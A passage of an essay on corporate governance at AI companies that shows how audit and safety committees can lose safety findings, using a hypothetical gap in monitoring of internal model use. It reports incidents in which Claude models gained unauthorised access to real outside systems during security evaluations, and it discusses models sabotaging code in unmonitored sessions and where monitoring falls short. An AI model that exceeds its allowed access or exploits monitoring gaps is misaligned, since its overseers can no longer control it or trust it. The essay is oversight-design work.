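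Meeting schedules would need more adjustment. bp's safety committee met five times in 2025, and BHP's has to meet only three times a year. An AI company's safety committee may have only weeks to act on a problem before a release, so Boeing's schedule of 16 meetings a year, about one every 23 days, would suit it better.

### What does not transfer

Auditors in older industries can often compare what they find with an established standard. Boeing bases its quality system on AS9100, an international standard for the aerospace industry. Engineers express the stability of a dam as a factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it, and the designers at Fundão aimed to keep theirs above 1.5. An auditor who doesn't design dams can still check whether the latest calculation is above 1.5. No comparable number exists for how reliably a test detects a model's ability to help build biological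 weapons, so an AI company's auditors and directors have to use more judgement. This strengthens the case for involving a committee that knows the field.

Standards make it harder for a manager to persuade a committee to dismiss a finding, but they don't guarantee safety. The Fundão dam collapsed despite its safety target, and someone has to redo the calculation when the structure changes.

Boeing's directors can also check their managers' reports against a regulator's findings. The FAA certifies aircraft designs and orders airlines to correct unsafe conditions, and federal investigators examine accidents. At least twice a year, Boeing's safety committee reviews the FAA's orders about Boeing aircraft and any significant communications with the agency. If managers report no problems in a month when the FAA has ordered urgent inspections, the directors will notice. An AI company's safety committee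 doesn't regularly receive comparable inspection results and orders, so it depends more on internal audit. Seeing internal audit's results only after managers have turned them into a plan may therefore be enough for Boeing's safety committee but not for an AI company's.

AI models also change much faster than tailings dams. Six and a half years passed between the first serious leak at Fundão and the collapse, so yearly auditors would have had six chances to raise the alarm about the same structure. With a major model release roughly every 110 days, yearly auditors at an AI company would examine one model in three or four, and the company may have replaced that model before they finish. They would therefore have to concentrate on the testing process that all the models go through.

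## How a safety finding can be lost between two committees

Auditors at an AI company can test the right process, find a real weakness and still see nothing change, because the finding has to reach directors who will act on it. With two committees, this can go wrong in at least five ways:

- neither committee's remit covers the matter
- both remits cover it, and each committee assumes that the other is acting
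- one committee passes the finding on in a summary that hides how serious it is
- one committee closes it on paper while the technical problem remains
- it arrives after the decision it should have informed.

### A gap in monitoring

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to monitor all internal use of a new model. Employees and automated agents start 50,000 sessions with the model each week. The internal auditors compare the company's computing records, which cover every session, with the monitoring team's logs. They find that 15,000 sessions a week, or 30%, are missing from the logs because one research cluster's traffic never passes through the monitoring software.

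The number is invented, but real gaps can be nearly as large. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to the table of contents in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

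The hypothetical finding is a safety matter because nobody would notice if the model sabotaged code in one of those sessions. It is a security matter because a thief with an employee's password could use the same cluster unobserved. It is also a disclosure matter because the company isn't keeping a promise it published. California's law on frontier AI forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the company could hardly rely on that exception if it repeated the promise after its auditors reported the gap.

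### Gaps and overlaps between remits

Suppose the audit committee's charter covers financial reporting and the security of the company's business systems, while the safety committee's covers the safety of released models. If internal audit finds a safety problem in an unreleased model, the audit committee can decline the finding in good faith because it concerns an AI model, and the safety committee can do the same because the company hasn't released the model. Boeing's board had a similar gap before the 737 MAX crashes.

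Such a gap is likely to arise over an AI company's internal use of its models, because written commitments about that use can be limited. OpenAI's governance framework covers only some of it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Dario Amodei defended that framework as necessary for flexibility. Outsiders are also unlikely to fill the gap, since Gomez and colleagues found that external assurance still largely excludes the risks of using a frontier model internally before its release.

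Broader charters solve this problem but can leave each committee expecting the other to act. If both charters mention internal use, both committees get the report on the monitoring gap. The audit committee's chair may leave it to the safety committee because it concerns model monitoring, while the safety committee's chair may leave it to the audit committee because it involves missing logs and a false public statement.

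Adding a second committee can make a safety finding more likely to be missed. Suppose a committee that knows it is solely responsible acts on 80% of the findings it should act on. If two committees acted independently and each kept up that rate, together they would miss only 4% of the findings. But if each relaxed because the other had the same report, and acted on only half, together they would miss 25%, more than the 20% a single committee would miss. In this example, sharing the responsibility helps only if each committee still acts on more than about 55% of the findings.

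This kind of loss is also hard to spot afterwards. At Blue Bell, the failure was fairly obvious from the board's minutes. Here, both committees' minutes would show that directors had received the finding, discussed it and asked sensible questions, even though nobody had told the research staff to connect the cluster.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the auditors' full report adds that the model had access to its own weights in 1,000 of the week's sessions, and that the company did not monitor 900 of them. The audit committee's staff then condense the report for the safety committee: "Monitoring covers 70% of internal sessions, and work to extend it is under way." The summary is accurate, but it omits that the company is missing 90% of the sessions in which monitoring matters most.

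This can happen without anyone being dishonest. People who summarise a report for busy directors naturally keep the overall figure and the good news about the remedy. The audit committee may also rate findings by how much money was lost, as it does for accounting weaknesses. The monitoring gap has cost the company nothing so far, so it might be rated "medium" and appear as one line among a dozen.

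A METR review shows that details left out of a report can change how readers judge a company's safety measures. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. After reading the internal version of the report, their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

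The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, including a part on important limitations. A careful reader could learn that the monitoring had limits, but needed the withheld examples to judge how serious they were. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report, and they called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The review compared what outsiders and insiders could read, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's directors received a weakened account. But a safety committee that gets only a summary is in much the same position as the public was.

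METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anyone who shortens an audit report for a committee could likewise attach a list of what they left out. A director who saw "breakdown of sessions by access to weights" on that list would probably ask for it.

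### Closed on paper

Suppose the research staff install monitoring software on the cluster in week 9. The audit committee receives a signed confirmation and a screenshot, and marks the finding as closed. But the software only stores records of the sessions, and no program or person reads them. Anthropic's report discusses monitoring after the fact separately from controls that block an action, and directors should ask which one the company means by "monitored". If the cluster has neither, the stored records would help investigators after a disaster but would not alert anyone to it.

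The company could also rewrite its framework to promise monitoring of "most" internal use. That might end the audit committee's interest, since the public statement would now be true, but it would do nothing about the 15,000 sessions. A committee responsible for only part of a finding can easily close the whole finding once its own part is finished.

Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents shows how an investigation can look finished when it isn't. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan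 missed some transcripts from models that also had internet access, including one with a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August only because they were assembling files for METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding any other cases of similar or worse severity. A committee that had closed the matter in July would have missed a quarter of the known incidents because of a mistake in the list of what to search, even though the staff had disclosed everything they had found. Auditors checking the hypothetical monitoring gap should again take their list of sessions from the computing records, because a session that escaped the monitoring software will not appear in its logs.

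Some safeguards fail without anyone raising a finding. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that it took eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier. An audit that only confirmed that the classifier existed would also have missed the gap.

To close the monitoring finding properly, auditors could start 200 harmless test sessions, choosing the routes at random in proportion to normal use, and check whether the monitoring team sees each one. If the team sees all 200, the auditors can be 95% confident that the company is missing no more than about 1.5% of sessions. They should test sessions with access to weights separately, because only about four of the 200 would be of that kind. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining technical and governance audits, partly to reduce mismatches between the true technical risk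 and the company's oversight of it. Here, an auditor would both read the signed confirmation and run the test sessions.

### Seventeen weeks or four

Suppose each committee meets every 13 weeks, the audit committee in weeks 0 and 13 and the safety committee in weeks 5 and 18. The auditors finish their report on the monitoring gap in week 1. If the report goes to the audit committee first, that committee discusses it in week 13 and passes it on, and the safety committee sees it in week 18, 17 weeks after the auditors finished it. If the auditors send it directly to both committees, the safety committee sees it in week 5, after four weeks.

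If the company plans to release the model publicly in week 12, the direct report arrives seven weeks before the release and the other six weeks after. If nobody fixed the problem, staff and agents would start 195,000 more unmonitored sessions during the extra 13 weeks. Managers have the report from week 1 and might well fix the problem on their own, so the delay matters most when they dispute the finding or keep postponing the fix.

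In this example, going through the audit committee adds either no delay or 13 weeks, depending on when the report is finished. A report finished between weeks 0 and 5 misses the safety committee's next meeting while it waits for the audit committee. One finished between weeks 5 and 13 loses no time, because the audit committee meets before the safety committee does. If reports are equally likely to be finished at any time, about 38% of them are delayed by 13 weeks, and the average delay across all reports is five weeks.

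| Calendar, for a report ready in week 1 | Wait if the audit committee passes it on | Wait if sent directly |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee in weeks 0 and 13, safety committee in weeks 5 and 18 | 17 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Both on the same day in weeks 0, 13 and 26, audit committee in the morning | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Both on the same day in weeks 0, 13 and 26, safety committee in the morning | 25 weeks | 12 weeks |

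A company whose committees meet on the same day can get a report to the safety committee 13 weeks sooner by holding the audit committee's meeting first. The longest wait is almost 26 weeks, which happens when the report is ready just after an audit committee meeting and the safety committee always meets shortly before the audit committee. Sending the report directly to the safety committee cuts the longest wait to almost 13 weeks.

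Holding more safety committee meetings helps much less if the report must go through the audit committee first. If the safety committee met every 23 days, Boeing's average in 2025, it would get a direct report within about three weeks. But a report sent through the audit committee would still wait until week 13, and could take 15 weeks in all.

These waits are long compared with the time between models. The 110-day interval that Gomez and colleagues cite is just under 16 weeks, but it comes from a 2024 source, and recent releases have been closer together. On June 26, 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about ten weeks later, on September 3. At one major release every ten weeks, a finding delayed 17 weeks will miss at least one release and often two, and a finding delayed 26 weeks will miss two or three. Even the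 four-week wait could be too long if a release were planned for the third week.

Direct distribution also leaves the audit committee unaware of the finding until week 13. Suppose the company publishes a safety report in week 8 that repeats its promise to monitor all internal use. The safety committee would have known for three weeks that the company was not doing this, but its members may not review public statements. The directors who do review them would learn of the finding five weeks after publication.

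### Where staff reports go

An engineer on the research cluster may notice the missing monitoring long before the auditors do. At Anthropic, the engineer could use the noncompliance policy, which lets staff report suspected breaches of the company's safety framework. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, read the policy and found that it allows anonymous reports through an outside system and seems to cover research partners and evaluators as well as employees and directors.

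The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also shares the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, reports about the officer's own conduct go to one or more directors instead, and the officer regularly updates the board on substantial cases. But a report on the monitoring gap would reach the board through the officer, who might have relied on the monitoring when judging the risk, and the framework does not name a committee to receive it.

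The policy applies only to breaches of the safety framework. AIWI notes that Anthropic handled other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published at the time. An engineer at a listed company may therefore have to decide whether the monitoring gap is a broken safety promise, a security weakness or a misleading statement to investors before choosing where to report it. If the gap affects the accounts, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also provides a channel to the audit committee. The directors would struggle to classify the gap, and an engineer who cannot see the committees' charters would find it harder.

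California's law gives some staff a reporting route that depends less on classification. Large developers must let employees who work on assessing or managing critical safety risks report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a serious catastrophic danger or has broken the Act. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. Since the reports go to directors, members of both committees should see them. But a report could still wait 13 weeks, as long as the committees' own cycle in the example, and when it goes to every director, each can easily leave it to another.

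The Act also requires a monthly update to the person who made the report. This may be its best protection against problems being marked as resolved before they are fixed, because an engineer who still works on the cluster will know whether the sessions now appear in the monitoring logs. The chief audit executive should see reports from all these channels, without names where the reporter asked for anonymity, but shouldn't run the channels. Three complaints about the same cluster would be a good reason to audit it sooner.

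### Remedies

Nobody seems to have tested how well remedies for these losses work at AI companies. But each can be compared with the monitoring example, and most require few resources.

One shared register of findings would give both committees the same list. The chief audit executive would keep it, and managers could add replies but not change the auditors' entries. The invented finding might look like this in week 1:

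| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | 15,000 of 50,000 weekly internal sessions unmonitored, including 900 of the 1,000 with access to weights |
| Rule | The framework requires monitoring of all internal use |
| Manager responsible | Chief information security officer |
| Committee that decides on the risk | Safety committee |
| Question for the audit committee | Where has the company said that it monitors all internal use? |
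| Next decision affected | Public release in week 12 |
| Evidence needed to close it | Test sessions from every route reach the monitoring team, and the company corrects any false statements |

The register would show when a finding falls outside both committees' remits, because the chief audit executive would be unable to name a committee for it. The chair of the board should then have to choose one within a few days. The register would do much less to prevent delays, since directors may open it only before a meeting. An attacker could also use it, so the company should limit who can read it and leave out details of how to avoid monitoring.

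The safety committee should get the auditors' own report directly, with a short summary by the auditors if the directors want one. Direct distribution addresses both lateness and softened summaries, costs almost nothing, and saves 13 weeks in the example. But when two committees have the same report, each is more likely to leave it to the other, so direct distribution works best with a named owner.

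A company with two committees needs to make one committee and one manager responsible for each finding, and preferably also name a committee member who can ask about progress between meetings. In the example, the head of research runs the cluster and the security chief runs the monitoring software, so each could truthfully say that the other has to act first. The company should make one of them responsible and have the chief executive tell the other to cooperate, because a finding assigned to both could be lost between them, just as it could between two committees.

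Urgent escalation is the only remedy that would help with a release in week 3. A rule could require the chief audit executive to call both chairs within two working days if a finding contradicts a public safety claim or bears on a decision due before the responsible committee next meets. The monitoring gap meets both conditions. The chairs could then hold a joint call in week 2, and the audit committee would know about the false promise well before the safety report in week 8. Auditors should be able to escalate before managers finish their reply, as long as the auditors say that the facts are provisional, so that a slow reply doesn't delay the warning.

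If the auditors produce 40 findings a year and escalate four, the chairs will give each urgent call a proper hearing, but they will soon treat the calls as routine if the auditors escalate 30. The committees could review the calls every six months and tighten or loosen the rule for escalating findings.

With joint closure, a finding that concerns both committees stays open until each has accepted the part it is responsible for. The safety committee would wait for the auditors' test sessions, and the audit committee for the corrected statement. This prevents work on the technical problem from ending just because the wording has changed. But if closing a finding requires a vote at two quarterly meetings, it could stay open for months after staff have fixed it, and directors will learn to ignore a list full of finished work. The committees should vote in writing between meetings and use joint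 closure only for findings that have two parts.

The committees should also reconcile their remits each year. Someone should write the responsible committee's name next to every commitment in the safety framework and every important public statement about safety. A company with 60 such commitments could probably do this in a day or two. It should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the framework, since a new promise about internal agents, for example, might otherwise have no responsible committee for most of a year. Each director could also write down which committee should have acted on each of the past year's findings, before they discuss them together. If four directors write "safety" and three write "audit", the company has found an overlap before it causes a serious finding to be lost.
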